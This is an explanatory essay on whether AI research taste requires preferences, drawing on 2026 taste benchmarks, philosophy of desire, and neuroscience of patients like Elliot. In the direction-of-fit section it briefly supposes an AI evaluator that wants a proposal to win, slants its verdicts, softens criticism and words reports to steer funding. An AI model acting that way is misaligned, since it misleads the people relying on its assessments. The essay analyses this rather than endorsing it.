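# Whether research taste and evaluative judgment require an AI to have preferences

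## Judging an idea good and wanting it pursued

Research taste is skill at judging which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. Scientists use it when they referee a grant application, choose a thesis topic or abandon an experiment halfway through. In 2026 several research groups published tests of how much research taste large language models have, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Judgments of taste are evaluative, which means they rate something as good, bad, better or worth doing rather than only describing it. People who make such judgments usually want the disease cured or the theorem proved, or at least want to have picked the idea that succeeds. Whether an AI needs to want anything like this to judge well depends on what "judging well" and "wanting" mean, and philosophers have long argued about both.

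Suppose a foundation wants a cheap malaria test that rural clinics can use, and it can fund only one of five proposals. It asks an AI to criticise proposal C, rank it among the five, and name the most promising one. To do this, the AI needs beliefs about chemistry, how large a trial must be to detect an effect, how often similar teams finish on time, and what a clinic can store without a refrigerator. It also needs some belief about what the foundation wants. It is harder to say what, if anything, the AI itself must want. It might want fewer people to die of malaria, or it might want only to give the foundation an accurate answer. Or perhaps it has nothing that should be called a want, and would still produce the same ranking.

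### What counts as good taste

Some definitions of taste rest on agreement with experts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it described the model as more "tasteful". A spokesperson said in Axios' *AI's taste test* that this meant the model's outputs come closer to "what an experienced practitioner in that domain would consider great work". Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built a test that also uses expert opinion as the standard. AI safety researchers scored research proposals from 1 to 5, and a model does well if, given two proposals, it picks the one that the researcher scored higher.

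A definition of this kind depends on agreement among experts, which can be poor. Before the researchers discussed their scores, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, the figure rose to 68 per cent, but only for verdicts in which the researchers were strongly confident. The finished test keeps the clearer cases, where a confident researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart.

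Taste can also be assessed against what experts do rather than what they say. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) define taste as the judgment of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. They give models a field's literature up to the end of 2025, have them write proposals, and compare these with the papers the field published in 2026. Agreement with a whole community depends less on one person's whims, but it is still agreement, and Zhong and colleagues grant that a proposal unlike any published paper may be a good direction that the field has not yet taken.

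Other definitions rest on results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed research problem with a numerical score and lets it design the experiments while another AI does the programming. Taste is measured by how little computing the model needs to reach a given score. If the best human expert reaches that score after 20 hours on a graphics processor and the model reaches it after 10, the model has twice the expert's taste by this measure. It would make no difference if an expert found every experiment ugly. But results can be used to measure taste here only because somebody has already decided what a good result is. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of taste also includes picking interesting problems, which their test leaves out.

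When nobody has fixed a score, the results still have to be judged. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) defines taste as judging which experiments are worth running before their outcomes are known. A separate program attempts every experiment the models propose, including those they ranked last, and three AI auditors then decide which were sound, valuable and new. Deciding which experiments were valuable is still an evaluation, so running them makes that evaluation better informed but doesn't remove the need for it.

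Citations fall somewhere between the two approaches. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they give impact a formula. If c₁(p) is the number of citations that paper p collects in its first year, c₂(p) the number in its second, and so on, then the impact of p is the sum of the expected values:

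I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

A model's power of judgment is how often it picks the paper with the larger I from two papers of the same field and date. In practice, Tong and colleagues compute I by summing citations over a finite number of years. Citations are results in the sense that they come later and can prove the judge wrong, but they also consist entirely of other scientists' choices. Tong and colleagues welcome this, citing David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They deny that scientific taste is simply subjective preference.

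*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) uses "taste" in a different sense. It includes instructions for AI research agents that describe research taste as subjective. The agent has to consider whether it has any strong preferences or simply follows the leaderboard, adopt a distinct taste, and work out a policy for keeping that taste after the next failed experiment. The example it is given to follow is Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on deep learning for years before the method was widely recognized. If taste means having strong preferences of one's own, it requires preferences by definition. Axios similarly distinguishes picking winners from knowing what you like. Whether taste requires preferences is an open question only if taste means picking winners, because a person or a machine can be good or bad at that whatever they like.

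### The shopper and the detective

Philosophers often separate believing from wanting by asking which should change when the mind and the world disagree. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the shopper's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and crossing out "butter" would not correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, describes the detective as repairing a mismatch by altering his list, and the shopper as repairing one by altering the contents of the basket.

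This difference is usually called direction of fit. A belief is like the detective's list because it has to match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's list because the world has to match it.

Anscombe also remarked that the shopping list does the same job whether the man wrote it himself or his wife gave it to him. In the grant example, the foundation's aim can play the same role for the AI as the wife's list does for the shopper. It sets the standard for the choice, though it began as someone else's want. But something in the man, such as affection, habit or dread of bringing home the wrong thing, still has to motivate him to go to the shop.

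"Has to match" is a metaphor, and Michael Smith tried in 1994 to replace it with an account of what beliefs and desires do. According to the passage quoted in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001), a belief that p, where p is any statement, tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that p is false. A desire that p tends to survive that perception, and it disposes the person to make p true.

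In the case of proposal C, the AI might judge that the trial is too small, and the foundation might then point to an appendix that describes a larger one. If the AI drops the criticism, the state behind it was behaving like a belief. Now suppose the AI also has a state with the content that C gets the money. News that the foundation is leaning towards D would not remove that state. It would affect what the AI does next, perhaps leading it to describe C's budget more gently or start looking for weaknesses in D. So if an evaluator desires an outcome, we should expect its verdicts to shift towards that outcome, whatever the evidence.

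Smith's account belongs to a family of views that define mental states by dispositions, that is, by what someone would do in various circumstances. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote the version that Robert Stalnaker gave in 1984. A person desires P if she is disposed to do things that would usually make P true, provided her beliefs are correct. She believes P if she is disposed to do things that would usually get her what she wants, provided P and her other beliefs are correct. This dispositional theory is so common that Timothy Schroeder, who rejects it, calls it the standard theory of desire.

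Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so no single act reveals either. A referee who ranks proposal D first may want a malaria test and believe that D's team will produce one, or he may loathe the team and believe that it will fail in public. Only his conduct across many situations can show which is true, such as what he does when he learns that D's chemistry is sound or when a stronger rival appears.

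The theory also sets a low bar, requiring neither feelings nor any particular inner machinery. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that even fairly simple learning programs could count as having beliefs. They note that, on some related views, a thermometer might have beliefs and desires. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett avoid that result by attributing beliefs and desires to a thing only where doing so explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact.

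Wanting to rank the proposals accurately, wanting the malaria test to exist and wanting C to win are three different desires. An AI that reliably produces accurate rankings, and changes its method when the method stops working, has something close to a disposition to bring accurate rankings about, so it may have the first desire on Stalnaker's undemanding definition. It could still lack the other two, just as a student can want full marks on an essay about the Reformation without wanting the Church reformed. Anyone who holds that a judge must want something therefore has to say what the judge must want.

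### A difficulty with direction of fit

Sobel and Copp think that the whole approach fails to explain what beliefs and desires are. Their objection starts with the perception in Smith's formula. Drivers on a hot, dry road often see what look like puddles ahead, but an experienced driver still believes that the road is dry. An appearance drives out a belief only if the person takes the appearance to be accurate. But taking it to be accurate is itself a belief, and a definition of belief cannot use belief as one of its parts. Smith's formula therefore gives wrong answers if the contrary state is a mere appearance, and is circular if that state is a belief.

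Sobel and Copp add cases in which Smith's test clearly gives the wrong answer. Fred is sure that it will not rain, and he remains sure even after he sees enormous black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain. By Smith's test, his conviction looks more like a desire than a belief, which seems absurd. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers while they are winning and loses interest when they start to lose. Her desire that they do well vanishes in just the situation in which, on Smith's account, it should endure. They find that the same problem arises if the test is about what beliefs and desires ought to do instead of what they tend to do.

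This leaves no clean test for telling belief from desire, though it does not make them the same thing, and Sobel and Copp do not suggest that it does. An AI that refuses to lower its score for C after being shown an error may want C to win, or it may just have a belief that resists evidence, like Fred. An AI whose enthusiasm changes promptly with the evidence may have no desires in the matter, or it may have desires that respond to evidence, like Sue. One has to look at several signs together. It also helps to speak of "belief-like" and "desire-like" states in machines, which leaves open whether they have beliefs and desires in the full human sense. A belief-like state is an internal state that ought to match how things are and that changes when it does not. A desire-like state is an internal state that moves a system to make things match it.

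### What "promising" means

The AI's verdict on the five proposals may not express a desire, even though "promising" is a word of praise. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, gave a reason to think so in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He pointed out that people use "value judgment" both for appraising judgments, which express approval or disapproval, and for characterising judgments, which are estimates of how far a thing fits some recognised type or standard.

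His example was anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells. The term is fairly clear but not perfectly precise, and a physiologist who calls an animal anaemic has to judge its blood count and other signs against what is normal for the species. This is a kind of verdict, but it doesn't commit her to thinking the anaemia is bad, and she may be delighted by it if she induced it for an experiment.

Holroyd (2023), in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, explains how to turn an appraisal into an estimate. An economist who writes "higher income increases welfare" endorses a view of what welfare is. She can avoid endorsing one by writing "if welfare is X, then higher income increases welfare". This conditional claim can still be false, and she still needs evidence for it.

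"Promising" can be analysed in the same way, because it usually means "likely to serve aim G", where the speaker and listener both have G in mind. In the grant example, with invented numbers, proposal C is for a new kind of test that has a 30 per cent chance of working and would reach 2 million people a year if it did. Proposal D improves an existing test, has an 80 per cent chance of working and would reach 500,000. If the foundation wants to reach as many people as it can on average, C is better, with an expected 600,000 against 400,000. If it wants to have some working test in clinics when the grant ends, D is better. The ranking changes with the aim, even though the chemistry is the same. The numbers of people reached serve as a utility function, a list of how much each outcome is worth to someone, in this case the foundation. The AI has to have the list and reason from it correctly,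 which it can do without having aim G itself, just as a pacifist historian can tell which of two generals had the better plan of attack.

Nagel made a similar point about means and ends. Economists may never agree on whether a society that guarantees everyone security against want is desirable, but with enough evidence they can agree on whether a purely competitive economy would produce one.

Holroyd himself raises a serious objection, which is that values still enter one step earlier, in the choice of standard. He imagines an economist studying class and saving who measures class by asking people which class they belong to, because this is easy and because she wants to respect their own account of themselves. Neither reason is evidence about what class really is. The same is true of the reasons for choosing G for the grant. When the foundation spells out its aim, it has made that choice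 itself. But people often ask only which proposal is most promising, and then the AI has to decide how a long shot compares with a safe bet, or whether experiments on animals should count against a proposal.

The AI could fill such gaps by predicting what the foundation would say if asked. That prediction is a belief about the foundation's values, and the foundation can correct it. Or the AI's own leanings, which nobody chose or noticed, could fill the gaps. Both may produce the same ranking of every proposal that anyone checks. So Holroyd's objection establishes that every verdict of "promising" depends on somebody's values, but not that those values must be the judge's.

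Spelling out the standard can also go on forever. Holroyd takes this worry from David Ludwig. A sociologist who wants to know how religiosity affects friendship, for example, must define both words, and the definitions will contain further words that people dispute. "Works in a rural clinic" is just as open-ended. Holroyd's practical answer is to make the standard explicit where people disagree about it and doing so is feasible. For the AI, this means that no instruction will ever be complete, and its understanding of what the foundation cares about has to cover far more than the foundation wrote down.

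A mathematician, however, may call a conjecture promising with no aim beyond understanding, and two mathematicians may differ over what would count as understanding it. In such cases, much of the disagreement about what is promising is a disagreement about G. An outsider can still predict what a given mathematician, or most mathematicians, would say, but it is much less clear than with the malaria test whether the outsider has taste or only knows about other people's.

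### Three senses of preference and three claims

"Preference" has at least three meanings in this debate, and arguments go wrong when they slide between them.

In its thinnest sense, a preference is a consistent pattern of choice. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) has models choose which direction to pursue from a given piece of research, and it separates cases in which a model stably prefers an option from cases in which the choice depends on the order of the options. Baig and colleagues' test uses an even thinner sense, in which a researcher who gave one proposal a 4 and another a 2 prefers the first, whether or not she would do anything to advance it. If the AI puts D above C every time, it prefers D to C in this sense. The claim that judgment requires preferences is then trivial, because ranking one option above another already counts as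 preferring it.

A preference can also be an internal state that steers choice. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe AI characters in a simulated town, each built from a language model and a text file that records its memories and goals. One character's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the character invited residents and asked what they would like to do there. The program fed the goal into the character's planning, so the sentence stating it is a good candidate for a desire-like state. A stable pattern of choice does not by itself show that an AI has such a state directed at the thing it chooses. The AI may put D first every time because it has accurate beliefs and has been given the foundation's aim, without any internal state that favours D.

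In the most demanding sense, wanting something means feeling a liking for it. The hedonic theory of desire holds that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If that theory is right and AI systems are not conscious, they want nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt the theory because an agent could act out of duty and take no pleasure in it. An AI's ranking of grant proposals would not settle whether it feels anything, since a system without feelings could produce the same ranking.

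The idea that taste requires preferences is really three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

The boldest claim is that a judge needs preferences to evaluate ideas well. If "promising" means promising relative to a goal, that counts against the claim, at least where someone has supplied the goal. The claim would gain support if judges without a stake missed things that judges with one notice, such as a flaw in a trial that only someone who badly wanted the test to work would look for.

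A more modest view is that a judge needs preferences to learn to evaluate well, even if the finished skill can run without them. Feedback on the design of an experiment can arrive within hours, but feedback on the choice of a project may take years, and a person who does not care how the project turns out may never gather enough of it. For a machine, an outside process can take the place of this motivation. A reward model, for example, is a network trained to predict which of two outputs people would rate higher, and a training algorithm adjusts it when it is wrong. Whether this process gives the network desires is open to dispute, because some philosophers define desire by its role in learning from reward.

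The last claim is that preferences are necessary for acting on an evaluation. It rests on an argument that philosophers trace to Hume, that beliefs alone never motivate anyone to act. Smith argues that having a motivating reason means having a goal, and that a goal is a state which the world has to fit, so a motivating reason must include a desire. Opponents reply that the belief that one ought to do something can be enough. In the grant example, something must turn the top line of the ranking into a payment. It could be a desire-like state in the AI, but it could equally be the foundation's treasurer or a few lines of code that send the money to the top-ranked proposal. The line between judging and acting is a little blurred, since writing a report to a foundation is already an act. A desire about the outcome would be involved if the AI chose its words for their effect on where the money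 goes.

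## People who can judge but do not want, and scientists who say taste is passion

Brain damage can leave a person able to say what is worth doing but unable to live by it. The best-known example is a patient called EVR, whom neurologists at the University of Iowa first described in 1985. One of them, Antonio Damasio, later called him Elliot in a book for general readers. If Elliot's judgment was sound and his wants were missing, his case is evidence that judging well does not require wanting. Some eminent scientists, however, have said that passion or a sense of beauty led them to their best ideas.

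### Elliot's tests and Elliot's life

Before his illness, Elliot was happily married with two children and a leader in his community, as *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* recounts. Then a tumour the size of a small orange grew above his nasal cavities and pressed both frontal lobes upwards. Surgeons removed it, along with the brain tissue it had ruined. Damasio writes in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that the lasting damage was on both sides of the brain, worse on the right, and mostly in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which covers the underside and inner faces of the frontal lobes. The areas that control movement and language survived.

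Elliot's IQ was in the superior range, and he easily passed a card-sorting test that many patients with frontal damage fail. Jeffrey Saver, a colleague of Damasio's, then tested the kind of judgment that Elliot seemed to get wrong every day. When asked how someone who had broken a spouse's flower pot could keep the spouse from getting angry, Elliot thought of as many relevant ways as healthy people did. When asked what might happen after a bank teller hands over too much money, he considered the consequences more often than the comparison group. He could also explain how a newcomer might make friends in a neighbourhood, and pick the most likely sequel to a cartoon of a social scene. His reasons for whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife put him between the fourth and fifth stages of a five-stage scale of moral reasoning.

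His own decisions were disastrous. At work he might spend a whole afternoon deliberating whether to sort a client's documents by date, size or relevance to the case. He lost that job and then others. He would compare restaurants' menus, seating plans and management for hours, drive to each one to see how busy it was, and still fail to choose (1985 report, quoted in Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023, *Economic and social values in the brain*). He ignored warnings from family and friends and put all his savings into a partnership with a man of doubtful reputation, which ended in bankruptcy.

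Damasio was slow to notice that Elliot told this story without signs of distress. After looking at pictures of burning houses and drowning people, Elliot said that subjects that had once stirred him no longer did. Damasio suspected that Elliot made bad decisions because, without feelings, he could not value some options above others, so none stood out.

The tests may have missed the problem because most of them required no choice. Elliot had to produce options and foresee their results, and he could do both. Once, after listing many workable plans, he smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" In the grant example, he could have written a good report on all five malaria proposals but might never have ranked one first, which is part of research taste.

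### Four decks of cards

The Iowa group invented a card game to reproduce Elliot's trouble in the laboratory. The player turns over one card at a time from any of four decks, without being told their payoffs or penalties. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, but occasional penalties total $1,250 for every ten cards, so ten cards lose $250 on average. Every card in decks C and D pays only $50, but the penalties total $250 for every ten cards, so ten cards gain $250 on average.

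Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues published the results in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). They paused the game periodically to ask players what they knew, and measured sweating through skin conductance. Healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat when about to choose from one, before they could say what was wrong with those decks. The Seattle Times, in *Study* (1997), reported that seven of the ten healthy players could explain the winning strategy by the 80th card, and that the other three still chose well. Patients with damage like Elliot's never sweated in anticipation, and some kept choosing from the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

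Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that experience links a possible choice to a bodily feeling, or to the brain's record of one, and that this feeling discourages or encourages the choice when it comes up again. The experiment seemed to support this, since healthy players had the feeling without the knowledge, while some patients had only the knowledge.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, gave evidence against the first half. The Iowa group had asked its players open questions, such as what they knew and felt about the game. People often leave things out when they answer such questions, especially things they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire that asked them to rate each deck and estimate its average result. With the original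 questions, they got much the same results as the Iowa group. With the questionnaire, nearly everyone who chose well could also say which decks were better and give figures to justify it. The students reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. The game therefore gives little reason to think that feelings guide people to the better decks before they know which decks are better.

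Sweating may not indicate which decks are bad. Maia and McClelland describe a version of the game, devised by other researchers, in which the good decks have larger wins and losses. Its players sweated more before choosing from the good decks but still chose them.

Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients have trouble abandoning a habit that used to be rewarded. One of the bad decks gives nine wins in a row before its first loss, of $1,250, so players learn to like it and then have to unlearn that preference. In a simpler experiment, patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes learned which of two patterns earned points. When the experimenters switched which pattern earned points, the patients could report the change but did not adapt to it. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, patients with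 ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their theory had never depended on players being ignorant, because it is about whether an emotional signal is present, whatever the player knows. They argue that abandoning a habit takes an emotional "stop" signal. They also ask why, if sweating follows from knowing which decks are bad, the patients who knew did not sweat. A possible answer in Maia and McClelland's paper is that the damage may have cut the path from knowledge to the body as well as the one from knowledge to action. The experiments do not decide between these explanations, but both sides accept that some patients knew the right choice and did not make it.

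### What the patients had lost

Elliot still wanted things after his operation. He collected junk, started businesses and married again. Messimeris and colleagues report that patients with this kind of damage find winning money as pleasant as other people do, and in the card game they seem to want the $100. But their overall verdict doesn't reliably guide what they do next.

Their judgment was also partly affected. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that such patients usually give normal answers to moral dilemmas, except when the dilemma involves seriously harming someone with one's own hands. In those cases they are more willing than other people to sacrifice one person to save several. They also tend to judge an act by its outcome and neglect the person's intention. Whether these answers are worse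 than most people's is partly a moral question.

Another complication is that the damage affects preferences in the thinnest sense, consistent patterns of choice. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed* (Henri-Bhargava et al., 2012) describes a 2007 study in which Fellows and Farah asked people to choose between pairs of famous people, colours and foods. Patients with ventromedial damage were more likely than others to choose in circles, taking A over B, B over C, and then C over A. If a person's choices really are circular, it is hard to say that she ranks the options at all.

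People can also choose in a circle when they have a consistent ranking but change it between questions. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, separated these two possibilities by asking the same questions many times. Thirteen patients chose between artworks, brands of chocolate bar and gambles, with some pairs repeated 15 times. They chose in circles more often than healthy people, in about 10 per cent of cases compared with 6 per cent. But each patient's choices fitted a model in which every choice follows some consistent ranking and the ranking varies from one occasion to the next. None of the 39 tests on the patients showed a significant departure from this model. So these patients still rank things, but less steadily. Messimeris and colleagues describe the effect as small.

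So the loss is not purely motivational. Someone whose ranking of five artworks changes from one day to the next is a less reliable judge of which one he prefers. He would not necessarily be worse at judging which one most museum visitors would prefer, or which grant proposal has a large enough trial. He can answer those questions from what he knows about visitors and trials, and Elliot's knowledge was intact. Elliot's trouble with the restaurants fits this reading, because nobody had told him how much the menu should count against the seating plan, and he could not decide that for himself.

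Asking people for a verdict is also different from making them live with it, and *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out how much this can matter. In studies of moral dilemmas, people's answers have no consequences, while in economic games they win and lose real money. Patients who coolly sacrificed one imaginary person to save several were also more likely than others to reject an unfair division of real money, though rejecting it left them with nothing. If they had simply lost their emotions, one would expect them to accept whatever they were offered.

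Elliot's case is therefore evidence only that a person can keep many accurate evaluative beliefs, and use them to answer questions, while those beliefs have little influence on what he does. He may still have wanted to answer the questions well, and Damasio thought he looked pleased with his long list of plans. The tests also covered situations such as broken flower pots and dishonest bank customers, where most adults know the sensible answer. None of the tests required him to recognise a good new idea.

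Elliot had also learned what he knew while his brain was healthy and his feelings were normal. People injured early in life are a better guide to whether learning requires such feelings. Damasio describes a patient whose frontal lobes were damaged around the time of his birth and whose behaviour was never normal. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues reported on two adults injured before they were 16 months old. Unlike Elliot, they did badly on tests of social and moral reasoning as well as in life. Two people is a small sample, and their injuries may have disrupted more than feeling. But the contrast with Elliot is what we would expect if people need emotional reactions more to learn such judgments than to keep making them.

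### Whether a sincere judge can be unmoved

Philosophers were arguing about people like Elliot long before his case was known. Eggers (2015), in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, describes motivational internalism as the view that moral judgment and motivation are internally or necessarily connected. Externalists deny this. They think people usually want to do what they judge right, but that this motivation has a separate source, such as sympathy, upbringing or a wish to be good. The debate is mostly about morality, but the same question arises for any judgment that something is worth doing.

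Internalists claim that anyone who thinks they should do something must have some motivation to do it, though a stronger motivation can outweigh it. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation*, someone gets out of an obligation by lying about a prior commitment. On the internalist view, he must still have had some motivation to meet the obligation.

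The traditional counterexample is the amoralist, who agrees that stealing is wrong, uses the word "wrong" as everyone else does, and can explain why particular thefts are wrong, but does not care. Externalists say that we can obviously imagine such a person, so the connection between moral judgment and motivation cannot be necessary. Internalists have often replied that he doesn't really judge stealing to be wrong and only knows that other people call it wrong.

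Depression is a more familiar case. Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that a tired or despairing person can see all the good she could do and have no desire to do it. A depressed biologist may know that her experiment would settle an important question and recommend it warmly to a student, yet be unable to make herself care whether anyone runs it. She still seems to believe that the experiment is worthwhile, and if anything, that belief is part of what distresses her.

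Adina Roskies used the brain-damaged patients in the same way in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003). She argued that internalism is either too weak to be interesting or strong enough that the patients show it to be false. Michael Cholbi replied that the patients have no moral beliefs. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), Roskies answered that, on his own assumptions, Cholbi could not explain the patients' behavior without granting them such beliefs. Other critics accept that the patients have moral beliefs but doubt that they are completely unmotivated. That doubt is hard to dismiss, because a man who spends hours trying to choose a restaurant may have plenty of motivation but too little ability to direct it.

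In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith offered internalists a compromise: if someone judges that she ought to do something, then either she has some motivation to do it or she is practically irrational. This easily fits the depressed biologist, because depression can make people practically irrational. It fits Elliot too. The amoralist is harder to explain, since nothing seems to be wrong with him. Smith compared him to a person blind from birth who uses colour words reliably with the help of a device that detects light. People dispute whether she has mastered the word "red", and the fact that she always applies it correctly does not settle the question.

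Smith defends the link between judgment and motivation by considering what happens when good people change their minds. If an honest voter becomes convinced that the party she opposed is right, her motivation normally changes too. An externalist has to explain this by a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith thought good people instead care directly about their friends, honesty and justice, and that someone who cared about these only because they were right would have a kind of moral fetish. Externalists reply that a person can have both sorts of concern. Caring only about doing what is required may also be a virtue in a hired reviewer, even if it seems like a fetish in a friend. A foundation would be happy with an adviser who cared only about serving whatever aim the foundation had.

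Even if Smith is right, his principle implies little about an AI that ranks grants. It applies to a rational agent's judgment of what she herself ought to do, whereas the AI judges what would serve the foundation's aim.

### Lewis's argument about desire and belief

Some philosophers go further than internalism and hold that wanting something is the same as believing it is good. If they are right, a judge who believes an outcome would be good already wants it. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988 and 1996 that this view contradicts the standard theory of how a rational person changes her mind.

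Let A be the statement that proposal C gets the money. Write P for how strongly a person believes something, from 0 to 1, and V(A) for how much she wants A, on the same scale. The view that Lewis attacked is then

V(A) = P(A is good)

He added a premise, which Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, call the invariance requirement. It states that learning that A is true should not change how much she wants A. The thought behind it is that to consider how much she wants A, she already has to imagine A being true. But if she learns A, her belief that A is good becomes P(A is good given A). So if her desire must equal her belief both before and after, and the desire has not changed, then

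P(A is good given A) = P(A is good)

Her belief that A is good must therefore be independent of whether A is true. This independence may hold at first, but ordinary evidence can end it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that C will get the money and, independently, a 50% chance that this would be good. A well-informed friend then tells her only that at least one of these is true. This rules out one of four equally likely cases.

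| Case | Before the remark | After it |
|---|---|---|
| C gets the money, and that is good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| C gets the money, and that is not good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| C does not get it, but it would be good if it did | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| C does not get it, and it would not be good if it did | 0.25 | 0 |

Her belief that A is good is now the sum of the first and third rows, which is 0.67. If she supposes that C gets the money, only the first two rows remain, and they are equally likely, so P(A is good given A) is still 0.5. The friend's remark doesn't change this number because, once C has the money, the remark is true whether or not the result is good. But the two numbers had to be equal, since her desire cannot be both 0.67, to match her belief, and 0.5, to stay the same when she learns A.

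Huw Price replied in 1989 that the equation should have used the conditional belief. How much she wants C to get the money should match how good she thinks that would be, supposing it happens. Both numbers are then 0.5 after the friend's remark, so the conflict disappears, and desire still depends entirely on belief.

In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) reply to Lewis differently. Lewis assumed that "A is good" expresses the same statement before and after she hears the remark. But on some theories of ethics, what "good" picks out depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, much as what "here" picks out depends on where the speaker is. If her state of mind changes, the statement her desire must match can change too, and Lewis's calculation no longer applies. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, since one can nearly always find some statement with the right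 probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that a reply can be easy and still succeed, and that established theories of what is right or good do tie it to the agent in this way.

Bradley and List question the invariance requirement itself. They separate purely factual statements, such as which proposal gets the money, from purely evaluative ones. If a person's beliefs about the two kinds are independent, they stay independent after the person learns any purely factual statement, and Lewis's conflict does not arise. The friend's remark causes trouble because it mixes the two. A then becomes evidence about what is good, so Bradley and List see no reason why her desire should stay the same when she learns that A is true. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson went further in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), arguing that the requirement is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision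 theory Lewis used.

Another, simpler objection to the equation is that it leaves out how good a thing might be. A small chance of a cure for malaria may be worth wanting more than a near-certain slight improvement to a thermometer, even though one is much surer that the better thermometer would be good. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, therefore argues that a rational person desires a thing as much as she expects it to be good, which depends on both how good it might be and how likely that is. He thinks both sides of the debate should accept this view, which is consistent with decision theory.

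Lewis's result thus rules out one simple equation but not several related ones. If he was right about the larger issue, a judge could believe that something is good without wanting it. If one of his opponents is right, a rational judge who believes that C's success would be good wants it, at least to some degree. But such a judge could still believe that C would serve the foundation's aim without having a view on whether that aim is good.

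### Passion and beauty in science

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that a scientist without passion could not tell what was worth studying. He argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that science has a practically unlimited supply of facts to choose from and that almost all of them are trivial. In his view, excitement about a discovery is part of the work of science because it marks the discovery as important. He thought passion also drives scientists across the gap between a problem and its solution, which no rule can tell them how to cross, and makes them try to persuade colleagues who do not yet see things their way.

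One of his examples shows how such an appraisal can go wrong. Theodore Richards won the 1914 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for measuring atomic weights with extraordinary accuracy. Chemists then learned that most elements are mixtures of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. In 1932 Frederick Soddy compared such measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some partly empty. Richards's figures were as accurate as before, but they no longer seemed to reveal anything deep about nature. Chemists valued the work less because they had learned a fact about atoms, so their earlier excitement had depended on a belief that could turn out to be false. A judge with the right beliefs about isotopes could have lowered its estimate of the work without ever being excited by it.

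Polanyi's case is stronger for the period before anyone has results. Scientists may have to work on a problem for years with little evidence that they will succeed, and passion is an obvious explanation of why they do. This supports the claim that people need desires to pursue an idea, and probably to gain the experience from which taste develops. It is weaker support for the claim that they need desires to recognise a good idea when a colleague describes one.

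The French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that feeling helps mathematicians recognize useful ideas. In a 1908 lecture he recalled stepping onto an omnibus at Coutances, while thinking about other things, and suddenly seeing that the transformations he had used to define a class of functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. To explain such moments, he supposed that the unconscious mind combines ideas in enormous numbers, nearly all of them useless, and that the few combinations that reach consciousness are those that appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty. Because useful combinations are generally beautiful, he thought, this sense picks out the useful ones, and a person who lacks it will never be a real creator.

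Poincaré also admitted that the sieve makes mistakes. Sometimes a mathematician feels certain of an idea that fails when checked, and Poincaré noticed that such ideas would nearly always have been elegant if true. The feeling therefore responds to elegance, which is a good but fallible sign of truth. He doubted that a machine could do the same sorting, because the rules are too delicate to put into words and people feel them instead. That doubt was reasonable when machines could only follow written rules. But a network trained on examples can apply standards that nobody has stated, so the difficulty of stating a rule is no longer a reason to think that applying it requires feeling.

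A sense of beauty need not be a desire. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that finding something beautiful involves pleasure but no interest in whether the thing exists. In his example, a man may disapprove of the vanity of rulers who spend their people's labour on palaces, and may be sure that on a desert island he would not bother to wish one into being. He may still like the look of a palace. If he does, then in the terms used here he has a felt liking without a desire-like state directed at the palace.

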